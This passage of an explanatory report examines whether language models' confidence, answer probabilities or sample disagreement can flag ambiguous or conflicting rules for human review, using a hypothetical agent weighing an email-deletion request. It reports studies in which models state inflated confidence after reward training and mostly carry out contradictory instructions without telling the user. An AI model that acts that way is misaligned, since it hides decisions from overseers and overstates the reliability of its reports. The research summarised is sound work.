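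The two models are from early 2025, but GPT-5 shows a similar pattern in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then changed little at high effort (0.121).

Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, told the copy to look for flaws, and asked how confident it was in the original answer. This reduced overconfidence in DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but increased it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

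*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that reasoning made answer probabilities less well calibrated in most settings, but made agreement among repeated answers better calibrated in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that could be compared. The worse calibration of answer probabilities fits the concern raised earlier about measuring them after the model's reasoning has already committed it to a conclusion.

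### Why models overstate their confidence

One proposed cause is that training changes what it rewards. A model first learns to predict the next token in existing text, and its average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70% of similar texts continue with "delete", the best probability for "delete" is 0.7. Preference training then commonly uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. If "delete" is rewarded in 70% of cases and "keep" in the other 30%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart, it gets the most reward by always answering "delete". Its probability for "delete" therefore moves towards 1, while its accuracy stays at 70%.

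*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* summarises work by Xie and colleagues (2026) that supports this account. They found that training a model to imitate example answers tends to keep confidence calibrated, whereas optimising for reward produces overconfidence. Stated confidence can also rise more directly if the people who compare answers prefer assured ones, because the model then learns to sound assured whether or not it is right.

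The chat format also seems to contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own than when a user offered it. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model.

Grading is another proposed cause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who point out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, so a developer who trains for high scores ends up training the model to guess.

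In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether different incentives would change a model's behaviour without retraining it. They told the model in the prompt that it would get one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points from answering, so answering scores better than abstaining only if p is above 0.7. In the same prompt, they asked for the model's confidence and listed some principles about truthfulness and evidence.

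Without a prompt announcing payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of factual questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the payoff prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. Its stated confidence was also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.104, compared with 0.172 when the researchers only asked for its confidence. But applying a threshold to the confidence it gave when only asked for it, set so that the model answered the same share of questions, left 32% of answers wrong. The payoff prompt was therefore slightly worse than the threshold at choosing which of this model's answers to hold back, despite its better calibration, but it did better than the threshold on the two other models in the main test.

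### Training for accurate confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence during training. They could, for example, penalize a model using the Brier score, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30. Stating 70% gives the lowest possible average, 0.21, so the model does best by reporting its real success rate.

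*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training of this general type, which rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors. After training, the model reported low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to make two estimates, each with a different target. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the question. This estimate's target comes from a group of attempts. After reasoning, the model estimates whether its specific answer is right. The first estimate could help a company decide whether to give a case to the agent, and the second could help it decide whether to act on the result.

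These gains are less certain to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Mei and colleagues warn that good calibration on one dataset does not guarantee it on another, and training fits a model to the questions its developer chose. The best evidence on transfer comes from a method that leaves the model unchanged. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records a model's past tasks, its stated confidence on each, and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the software finds the 50 most similar past cases in which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often it was right. The model then reads those cases and revises its estimate. The final score is the average of the past success rate and the revised estimate.

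In tests with four models on nine benchmarks, the method's AUROC matched or beat that of agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons. Holding back the least confident 10% of results raised the success rate on agent tasks by up to 8.7 percentage points. A record taken from another dataset or model usually worked with slightly lower accuracy, but it failed where the two models made different mistakes. Calder could keep such a record for its agent, but only for tasks where someone later finds out whether the agent was right.

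### A genuine conflict has no answer key

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all require someone to mark each answer right or wrong. In their formal definitions, Mei and colleagues include only questions with one fixed answer, and Matta and colleagues assume that exactly one answer is correct. A genuine conflict has no correct label, so these metrics cannot include the case of the valve emails.

Calder could score the agent against the head of compliance's eventual decisions, but the scores would then measure how well it predicts those decisions, not how well it recognises that a case needs one. Suppose readers are evenly split over deletion, the agent reflects this by stating 50% confidence in it, and the head of compliance then chooses deletion. The agent's Brier penalty would be 0.25, compared with 0.0025 if it had stated 95%. An agent trained on these decisions would learn to guess the likely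 ruling, and it could come to state high confidence before anyone had ruled.

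## Does a model's confidence fall when rules are ambiguous or in conflict?

Even without an answer key, researchers can compare a model's confidence with how much human readers disagree. The model should be confident when nearly all readers interpret a rule the same way, and less confident the more they disagree.

A model's confidence can be too high overall, or it can fail to fall in contested cases, just as calibration and ranking can fail separately on questions with known answers. If Calder's agent states 98% confidence in clear cases and 90% in contested ones, both figures may be too high, but the company can still escalate everything below 95%. If the agent states 93% in both kinds of case, no threshold can separate them. A report that a model is overconfident could refer to either problem.

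### Insurance disputes that divide readers

One detailed comparison of models with human readers concerns vague terms, not conflicts between rules. Some American judges and legal scholars have suggested that language models, which are trained on so much ordinary English, can show how ordinary people would understand a legal text. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, described asking language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case about an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are good enough for this.

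The researchers used 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study by Waldon and colleagues. Each dispute quotes a definition from a policy, describes a loss, and asks whether the policy covers it. In one, the policy covers a car and the accessories inside it, and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS navigator. About 30 people had judged each dispute, answering yes, no or "can't decide". The 15 models had to answer yes or no, so the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer, which was the only way it could show doubt.

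The researchers put every dispute to every model in nine wordings. One changed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered the two verdicts as options A and B. Although the facts and the policy stayed the same, the model gave each verdict at least once in 2,061 of the 2,070 pairs of model and dispute.

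Some of the wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, would confuse people too. But when the researchers left out the four wordings that most often led to answers contradicting a model's usual verdict, the answers to the other five agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4 was more consistent than most models, with at least eight of its nine answers matching in 68 of the 138 disputes.

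Several models' verdicts hardly varied from one dispute to another. With the plain yes-or-no wording, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of those six gave it in all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks, which are occasionally right by accident.

The researchers subtracted each model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered", then measured how well this difference predicted the share of people who said "covered". They used R², the proportion of the variation in human answers that a straight line through the model's scores accounts for. It is 0 if the scores don't help predict the human split and 1 if they predict it perfectly. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.60 with the plain wording. The largest Llama model trained to follow instructions reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.27.

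GPT-4's probabilities were too extreme on average and also leaned towards refusing cover, and its fitted line helps to separate these two problems. A calculation from the line's published slope and crossing point predicts that when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", only about four in five people would agree. When it put all its probability on "not covered", about three in ten people would still say "covered". A developer who knew the line could use it to adjust GPT-4's probabilities and correct both errors.

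Even with the best cut-off for GPT-4's scores, the model predicted the majority's verdict in only 83% of disputes. The researchers could choose that cut-off only because they already had the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61% of disputes.

In one such dispute, a sculptor called Belinda fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint runs through the floor and damages her walls. Her home insurance covers damage from a "sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 0.85 higher than for "not covered", so it was between 0.85 and 0.93. Only 17% of people agreed that the policy covered her. The question was about how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house is one, so the model may have considered only that phrase and overlooked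 the word "water".

Most people found Belinda's case fairly easy, so the model's answer was more a confident mistake than a failure to notice ambiguity. An agent with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have approved her claim without asking anyone.

R² also has a weakness as a test of an escalation trigger, because it mostly rewards a model for leaning in the right direction. A model could get a high R² by separating losses that are plainly covered from those that plainly aren't, yet still be nearly certain about the disputes in between. Purushothama and colleagues regard answer probability as the chance that the model will produce a particular word, not as confidence. That chance need not match the chance that the answer is correct.

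### Whether newer models do better

The models in the insurance study are old, and most had little training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because they were testing the claim that a huge amount of text is enough. GPT-4, the exception, is now several generations out of date.

A follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026), summarised by Purushothama and colleagues, tested GPT-5 on similar material with new human judgments. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's answers were fairly robust to changes of wording but still did not correlate well with people's. This consistency is useful in practice because a threshold set with one wording is more likely to work with another. It can also hide a mistake, because a developer who checks a verdict by rephrasing the question will get the same verdict.

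Reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from responding to irrelevant details either. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tests 19 models, including reasoning models, on constitutional arguments. The models chose the correct label in fewer than 70% of about 196,000 evaluations, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments heavily influenced their answers. Open reasoning models did worse than some mid-sized models without reasoning. These arguments had correct labels, so the result concerns errors rather than ambiguity. Still, a confidence score that changes with irrelevant features would be a poor guide to either.

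Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, used questions from real American cases and found that models predicted how people would read a text about as well as judges did. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of his questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez considers this a reason to use models alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation. Purushothama and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from similar numbers, because a judge cannot reliably tell which answers are wrong.

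In response to such worries, Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so lawyers can choose when to be sceptical. They also criticise an experiment by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who had a model rewrite each of five contract questions 2,000 times. They object that Choi reported how widely the answers spread but not how often the final verdict changed. The insurance study does count changed verdicts, and they were nearly universal for its older models. A larger problem for Arbel and Hoffman's argument is that measuring uncertainty only helps if it is higher in the cases that deserve scepticism, and GPT-4's probability in Belinda's case would have reassured a lawyer instead.

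### Moral choices and content moderation

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer et al., 2023) tested whether models are more uncertain in ambiguous cases than in clear ones. The study gave 28 models 687 moral choices with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to tell a white lie. It measured a model's uncertainty by how much its choices varied across repeated and reworded versions of the question. Most models picked the commonsense action in the obvious cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, which is the pattern needed for low confidence to trigger a human decision.

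Some models, however, had clear preferences in ambiguous cases, so a trigger would have missed those cases. Others were uncertain in obvious cases because their answers depended on the wording, so a trigger would have escalated those cases unnecessarily. The ambiguous cases were also quite unlike the obvious ones, but Calder needs its agent to distinguish two deletion requests that differ by one clause, which is probably harder.

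*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined nine models that label messages to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. The models tended to be overconfident, and their calibration was particularly poor on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Temperature scaling helped. In this method, the developer divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

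Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence, but like the relabelling of percentages described earlier, it doesn't change the order of the messages. With a constant of 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90 become about 0.88 and 0.75, and two messages that both had 0.93 still tie, at about 0.78. The guard-model tests also used fixed labels, so they don't show whether confidence was lower for messages that moderators would disagree about.

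These studies of insurance, morality and moderation measured confidence using answer probabilities or variation among answers. None had models state their confidence as a percentage, so the studies don't show how stated confidence would behave in the same cases. It might do better or worse, since the two kinds of score sometimes agree poorly on factual questions.

### Do models notice conflicting instructions?

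Calder's problem is a clash between two rules, and the closest evidence comes from prompts with contradictory instructions. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 100 detailed writing tasks and adds instructions that contradict earlier ones. In one task, the first instruction requires an email of exactly five sentences and a later one requires at least ten.

The researchers first asked models directly whether a prompt contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real conflicts and raises few false alarms. Random guessing scores about 49%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.3%, while most of the smallest models did no better than guessing.

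Conflicts between instructions of different kinds were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% when both instructions concerned the same thing, such as length, and 74.6% when they concerned different things, such as a required phrase and a required tone. Calder's policies resemble the harder kind, because one is about keeping records and the other is about personal data.

He, Zhang and colleagues then gave six models the contradictory tasks without mentioning the conflicts. When a prompt contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without pointing them out in 97.5% of cases, satisfying some instructions and ignoring others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it told the user about the problem in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and saying how it would resolve the conflict before going ahead in the other 9%. Some models acknowledged problems more often when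 there were more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of prompts with one or two conflicts and 64% of those with five or six.

The models could often find a conflict when asked to look for one, but they didn't mention the same kind of conflict while doing the task. So if an agent deletes Calder's emails without comment, its model might still have identified the conflict if the developer had asked about it in a separate step.

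He, Zhang and colleagues greatly changed four models' behaviour by adding a prompt that told the models to check for conflicts and ask the user about any they found.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, no added prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked when there was no conflict, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
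| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Without the prompt, none of the four models ever asked a needless question. With it, questions about real conflicts rose much more than needless ones, so the prompt didn't just make the models ask more about everything. If we treat asking as low confidence and not asking as high confidence, GPT-4o's AUROC rises from about 0.5, which is chance, to 0.78, and Haiku's reaches 0.81. The models had information about which prompts were contradictory that their ordinary behaviour didn't reveal.

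False alarms would still be a burden. Suppose Calder receives 1,000 requests and 20 of them involve a real conflict. An agent with GPT-4o's rates would ask about 19 of those and about 392 of the others, so fewer than one in twenty of its questions would concern a real conflict. These four models are old, and a current one may well ask more selectively.

The order of the instructions also matters. When a model followed only one of two incompatible instructions, it tended to follow the later one. For Calder, an agent might delete the emails if the privacy policy comes last in its prompt and keep them if the retention policy does. A developer could check for this by swapping the two policies and running the case again. If the verdict changes, the model's confidence in either run is not a good reason to act on it.

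*ConInstruct* leaves out what makes conflicts between policies difficult, though. Its annotators rewrote any conflict that a reader might dispute, so every final prompt was plainly contradictory or plainly not. For example, they didn't accept "the email must be brief" as conflicting with a limit of 150 to 200 words, because "brief" has no fixed length. No prompt had two instructions that seem to conflict and a third that determines which one prevails. A model could therefore score perfectly by flagging every apparent contradiction, but it would then escalate Calder's settled version along with the genuine conflict.

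An agent also can't notice a conflict between two rules unless it has read both. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga (2026), in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, discuss three treaties on marine biodiversity whose obligations overlap and sometimes diverge. They cite an experiment in which four models searched 377 provisions of these treaties for the ones relevant to 15 legal questions. The best model found only 53% of the relevant provisions. It mostly missed duties that depended on several conditions or were scattered across treaties, which are the provisions that interact in the most complicated ways. If Calder's agent retrieves the privacy policy but never opens the retention policy, high confidence would be reasonable given what it had read, and the mistake would be in the search.

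### The argument that models collapse ambiguity

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that when a contested term has several legitimate interpretations, models tend to settle on one, bypassing the argument and negotiation through which people usually work out what the term means. They call this ambiguity collapse, and they exclude words with several senses when only one fits the context. In one of their examples, a school district in Iowa had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts", and in 2023 it used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having staff review each book.

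People and institutions constantly choose one meaning for ambiguous language, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, and a model often has to do the same to be useful. The researchers think models differ because they are cheap and always available, so one reading can affect a very large number of decisions. Users also tend to accept a polished reply as final, when they might have argued with a colleague. A court that decides what a word means publishes its reasons under its own name and can be challenged on appeal, while a chatbot's choice usually isn't subject to any such procedure.

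Some of the harms they describe apply directly to a company that uses an agent. The power to interpret the rules moves from people who must justify their decisions to the model's developers. The model's values can replace the company's in an answer that looks neutral. An early interpretation can also become entrenched if later work reuses it. This would happen if Calder's agent saved its first verdict in a file of past decisions and consulted that file the next time.

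This argument is conceptual, not a measurement, and it concerns what models write more than the probabilities they assign. The difference matters for an escalation trigger. If a model gives deletion a probability of 0.55 and always writes the more likely word, every customer gets the same answer, but a developer who reads the probability can still see that the choice was close. If the model gives deletion 0.97, neither the reply nor the probability shows the ambiguity.

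Some evidence suggests that the loss can extend beyond the final wording. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities that the law leaves to judgment, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how long police can reasonably hold a driver at a traffic stop. About half the people, like the models, gave a reasonable amount, and the rest gave an ideal one. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, sampling its words at random, so a model that gave weight to several numbers could have produced different answers.

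The models' answers generally fell within the range of human answers but varied less, and some models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also favoured governments and companies more than people's answers did, and were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and want more systematic research. If the patterns hold up, then when a model's answers collapse to a single reading of a rule, that reading is not a neutral average of the public's views.

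Comparing the spreads requires caution, because 20 answers from one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people answering once. A person with a settled opinion would also repeat it. The models also had to give a number with no reasoning. Whatever the reason for the repetition, if a model gives the same number each time on a question that divides people, a company looking for a signal of ambiguity won't see one in the spread of its answers.

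A model's judgments can match the usual human view without its confidence reflecting how much people disagree. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) found that models judging whether someone had been careless gave more weight to what other people commonly do than to whether a precaution was economically efficient, as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. This is good evidence that models have learned how laypeople reason about carelessness, but not that models become less confident when laypeople are evenly divided.

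Waldon and colleagues had already seen the problem in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which predicted more agreement among people on the insurance disputes than there was. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the error, so at least some of it came from how they had asked the question.

### What happens when a model can answer "it depends"

Most of these experiments required models to choose, which may be the main reason the models looked decisive. Adding an option to remain undecided changes the results. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between general values, which are closer to conflicts between rules than vague terms are. Its 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and justice, came from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave.

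Researchers asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and separately gave them 3,000 concrete dilemmas in which values conflict. In one condition the models had to pick a side, and in another they could also answer "depends" or "equal preference". When asked about values in the abstract, every model chose one of these neutral options at least 48% of the time, and some always did. Forcing a choice had made those models look much more decisive than they were, which counts against the idea that models settle on one answer in ambiguous cases whatever the prompt.

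The neutral answers also seem to be informative. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values by its abstract answers and again by its forced choices in the dilemmas, then measured the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose between abstract values and about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" instead. The comparisons in which it still picked a side predicted its choices in the dilemmas better, as we would expect if "depends" had removed its weaker preferences.

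The results were less encouraging when the dilemmas also had neutral options. Llama models mostly still chose a side, while two versions of a small Mistral model took a neutral option in nearly every dilemma. Many models gave so few definite answers that the correlation fell to about zero or below. A model that answers "depends" to almost everything, or to nothing, is useless for escalation because its answers don't separate the cases a human should see from the rest.

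The experiment doesn't show whether models choose "depends" in the right cases. All the dilemmas were designed to involve a trade-off, with no easy ones for comparison, and the researchers didn't measure how much people disagreed about each. Adding a "depends" option to Calder's prompt would correct one cause of excessive confidence, but Calder would still have to check that its agent chose it more often in the genuine conflict than in the settled version.

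Models may doubt too much as well as too little. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (Wardas, 2026) reports that reasoning models got worse at classifying clauses from German employment contracts. A model that keeps looking for complications in a plain clause could escalate it needlessly.

A company may not be able to resolve these conflicts by giving its agent a ranking of values. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking at the top of its prompt before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the model's choices match the ranking, and the Claude models followed their stated rankings less closely than before. Earlier work they cite had more success with three values than with six. A narrow clause such as Calder's, which says that deletion requests prevail in a particular situation, is much more specific than a ranking of 16 abstract values and may work better.

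"It depends" is also too coarse an answer for Calder, because the agent could reasonably give it both when the contract status is missing and when the policies conflict. Nanda and colleagues propose three kinds of output for treaty questions. The system gives a definite answer if the provisions it has found agree. If they conflict, it sets out the competing obligations and marks the law as contested. If it may have missed relevant provisions, it warns that its answer is incomplete.

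They illustrate the second kind with a commercial product developed from marine samples and an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. One treaty requires sharing the benefits with the community but does not apply to the high seas, where some of the samples came from. Another treaty covers the high seas but does not settle how it relates to the first.

They say they want these outputs because models sound equally confident about settled and contested law, but they offer no measurements of this. Their proposal does not depend on the model's confidence, however. Experts would write down who owes what to whom under each provision, and software would compare these entries to find duties that overlap or clash. Calder could do something similar on a small scale by listing which kinds of record each policy governs and what it requires staff to do with them. The valve emails would then appear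 under both "keep for seven years" and "delete on request", and the software could flag them even if the agent reported 90% confidence.

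## Does asking one model many times reveal ambiguity?

If an agent has no firm view of what two conflicting policies require, it may give a different verdict when someone asks again. It is therefore natural to test whether sample disagreement, the variation among those verdicts, signals ambiguity. Two of the studies below use factual questions, many with more than one acceptable answer, and a third uses single policies, many of them vague, so the main evidence about this signal does not come from conflicts between rules.

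### Temperature, grouping and entropy

The developer controls how much the answers vary with a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by it before drawing each token, as in the temperature scaling described earlier. At a temperature of 1 it uses the model's own probabilities. Below 1 it favours the likeliest tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always picks the likeliest one. If a model chooses between two one-word verdicts with probabilities p and 1 − p, a temperature of T changes p to

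p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

Suppose Calder's agent gives deletion a probability of 0.78, as in the invented figures used earlier.

| Temperature | Chance of deletion in each run | Chance that all ten runs choose deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 47% |
| 1 | 78% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 1% |

Every row uses the same policies and the same model. Ten matching verdicts at a low temperature are therefore weak evidence that the policies have a settled reading, and a threshold chosen at one temperature does not apply at another.

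When answers are longer than a word, the developer also has to group them by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method described earlier, in which a second model checks whether two answers imply each other. They call the entropy over the resulting groups semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). OATML, their research group at Oxford, explains the steps in a 2024 blog post of the same title. The developer samples about five answers, groups them, adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, and computes the entropy of the totals.

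A simpler version, described in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), uses how often each meaning occurs instead of the probabilities. OATML estimates that sampling and comparing the answers takes roughly ten times as much computing as answering once. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) skips the check for implication and groups answers by the distance between their numerical representations.

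Grouping errors can look like ambiguity. In one of OATML's examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the software put them in different groups and reported high uncertainty. Suppose five of ten answers about the valve emails are "delete them", three are "delete them and tell the customer", and two are "keep them". The entropy is 0.72 if the answers are grouped by verdict. It rises to 1.49 if the software puts the answers that mention telling the customer in a separate group, although the model favours deletion just as strongly. Calder could avoid this by making the agent end each answer with a fixed verdict, "delete" or "keep", and counting only the verdicts.

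### Why a model can answer consistently when people disagree

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch errors they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. The method does not catch a mistake that the model makes every time. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come from systems that are confident and systematic.

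An agent that always resolves a conflict the same way is systematic in this sense. Suppose readers split evenly over the valve emails, but the agent gives deletion a probability of 95%. The chance that ten runs all choose deletion is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten independent readers would all agree about once in 500 attempts. If Calder escalates whenever at least three of the ten runs differ from the rest, this rule catches the conflict about 1% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of ten identical verdicts rises to 97%.

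Running the agent a hundred times would produce about 95 verdicts for deletion and five for retention. This would estimate the agent's own 95% more precisely but come no closer to the readers' 50%. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* makes this criticism more generally, arguing that most uncertainty quantification methods measure how consistent a model's outputs are with one another, so they miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

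Repeated sampling could still reveal ambiguity if models usually give varied answers to questions people disagree on. Two studies of this seem at first to contradict each other.

### Does repetition work on ambiguous questions?

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM model on questions that people had typed into Google. Many could mean more than one thing. For instance, the answer to "Where does the new fallout game take place?" depends on which Fallout game the person means. The prompt included examples of an ambiguous question followed by one specific interpretation and then the answer, so the model could choose an interpretation before answering.

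The researchers took PaLM's answer at temperature 0, sampled ten more at 0.5, and used the share that matched the first answer as a confidence score. They evaluated both this score and answer probability by AUROC, the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one.

| Questions | Answer probability | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Mixed, about half ambiguous | 0.731 | 0.821 |

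The two scores did about equally well on clear questions, but on the mixed set answer probability got much worse while repetition hardly changed. Repetition had a larger practical advantage for a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions. The model could answer 53% of the mixed set with 80% accuracy when repetition was used to decide which questions to answer, compared with 27% when answer probability was used. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. On the mixed set, repetition had an AUROC of 0.769 with three samples, 0.801 with five and 0.821 with ten.

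However, repetition predicted whether the answer was acceptable but not whether the question was ambiguous. Cole and colleagues separately tested four ways to detect ambiguity: counting disagreements, counting distinct answers, checking whether the model offered an interpretation, and asking the model to label the question. The best method was right 58% of the time, while always answering "ambiguous" would have been right 53% of the time.

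They suggest that the task may be hard because nearly every question is somewhat ambiguous. Someone who asks where the World Cup will be usually wants to know the country, but a fan who lives there might want to know the cities. The labels therefore depend partly on the people who wrote them, so the poor result may not be due entirely to the model. Still, this discouraging result is the most direct evidence on whether disagreement among samples detects ambiguity.

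### Why the same spread can mean two things

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, ask whether a model's uncertainty reveals its errors when a question has several correct answers. They define error differently from Cole and colleagues. Each question has a true distribution p*, which gives every correct answer a share, and the model has its own distribution p. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p*:

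KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* log₂(p*/p).

This error is zero only when the two distributions match. They define the model's total uncertainty as this error plus the entropy of p*, which is the ambiguity in the question.

Here is the error for two models, each choosing between two answers.

| Model's probabilities | Error if only the first answer is right | Error if both are equally right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.20 |
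| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

High entropy is a good warning when only one answer is right, because the model that spreads its answers has the larger error. When both are right, the spread is correct and the confident model has the larger error. Tomov and colleagues prove that nothing calculated from p alone can distinguish these two cases. So for Calder, ten identical verdicts could come from an agent that has correctly applied a clear clause or from one that is badly overconfident about a real conflict.

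To test this, the researchers needed questions with several correct answers, and the share of responses each answer should get. They estimated the shares from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. For example, a model asked to name one princess in the film *Frozen* should say Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%, because the searches found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question from three open models, each in two versions, one trained to follow instructions. They scored semantic entropy by how well it ranked questions by the model's error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

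On trivia questions with one right answer, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the model. On two sets of questions with several right answers, it scored between 0.52 and 0.59 and between 0.57 and 0.67. Methods that read the model's internal states or compared three different models also did much worse on questions with several right answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods did worse than chance at ranking the model's errors, as expected from the table above.

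The signal was weaker for larger models on the first of those two sets. In the Gemma 3 family, semantic entropy scored 0.69 for the smallest model and 0.52 for the largest. The smallest model often had not learned any of the right answers and gave scattered guesses, so its entropy did indicate missing knowledge. The larger models had learned more, and their answers varied less.

For the versions trained to follow instructions, entropy fell to zero on most questions, including ambiguous ones, a result that appears in an appendix but matters most for escalation. These models kept giving one acceptable answer and almost never mentioned the others. They are small models from 2024 and 2025, and a current one could behave differently. But companies deploy models with this kind of training, and if those models behave the same way, an escalation trigger based on disagreement between samples would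 rarely fire.

The *Frozen* question shows why the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If a model answers "Elsa" ten times out of ten, Cole and colleagues count that as a confident right answer, because they accept any valid interpretation. Tomov and colleagues count it as a large error with no warning, because the model ignored Anna. Repetition can therefore be a good way to predict whether an answer is acceptable, but a poor way to tell whether it is the only acceptable one. A company can use it to help its agent avoid plain mistakes, but finding a genuine conflict requires knowing whether other answers are acceptable too.

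Neither study involved people disagreeing about a rule. Everyone can accept that *Frozen* has two princesses, whereas each side among Calder's readers thinks the other is wrong. Wikipedia counts are also a debatable standard for how often a model should give each answer, as Tomov and colleagues acknowledge, and no equivalent count exists for a company's policies.

### One model in the role of many readers

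If a model's answers vary too little, a developer can add variation by prompting it to act as different simulated readers. Each simulated reader judges a case from a particular person's viewpoint or by a particular method of interpretation. Dong and colleagues, whose conflict score appeared earlier, use simulated readers in DELTA, a four-step measure of how ambiguous a policy is.

GPT-5 first takes two versions of a policy and writes cases, which are short scenarios that comply with one version but violate the other. This directs it to the details that readers are likely to dispute. Next, it lists 30 people affected by the policy, in pairs with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. It then expands each person's description to five sentences, adding one at a time. For a question about reducing the prison population, one of the people was a 67-year-old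 homeowner in Michigan. GPT-5 added that someone had stolen her car and that she wanted any savings to pay for neighbourhood patrols.

In the third step, a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, takes the role of each of these people and judges every case under every policy. In separate queries, it answers yes or no to whether the policy permits the case and whether the policy prohibits it. A person who says yes to both or no to both counts as undecided, with a value of 0.5. The researchers then compute the conflict score for each case and average these scores to get a score for the policy.

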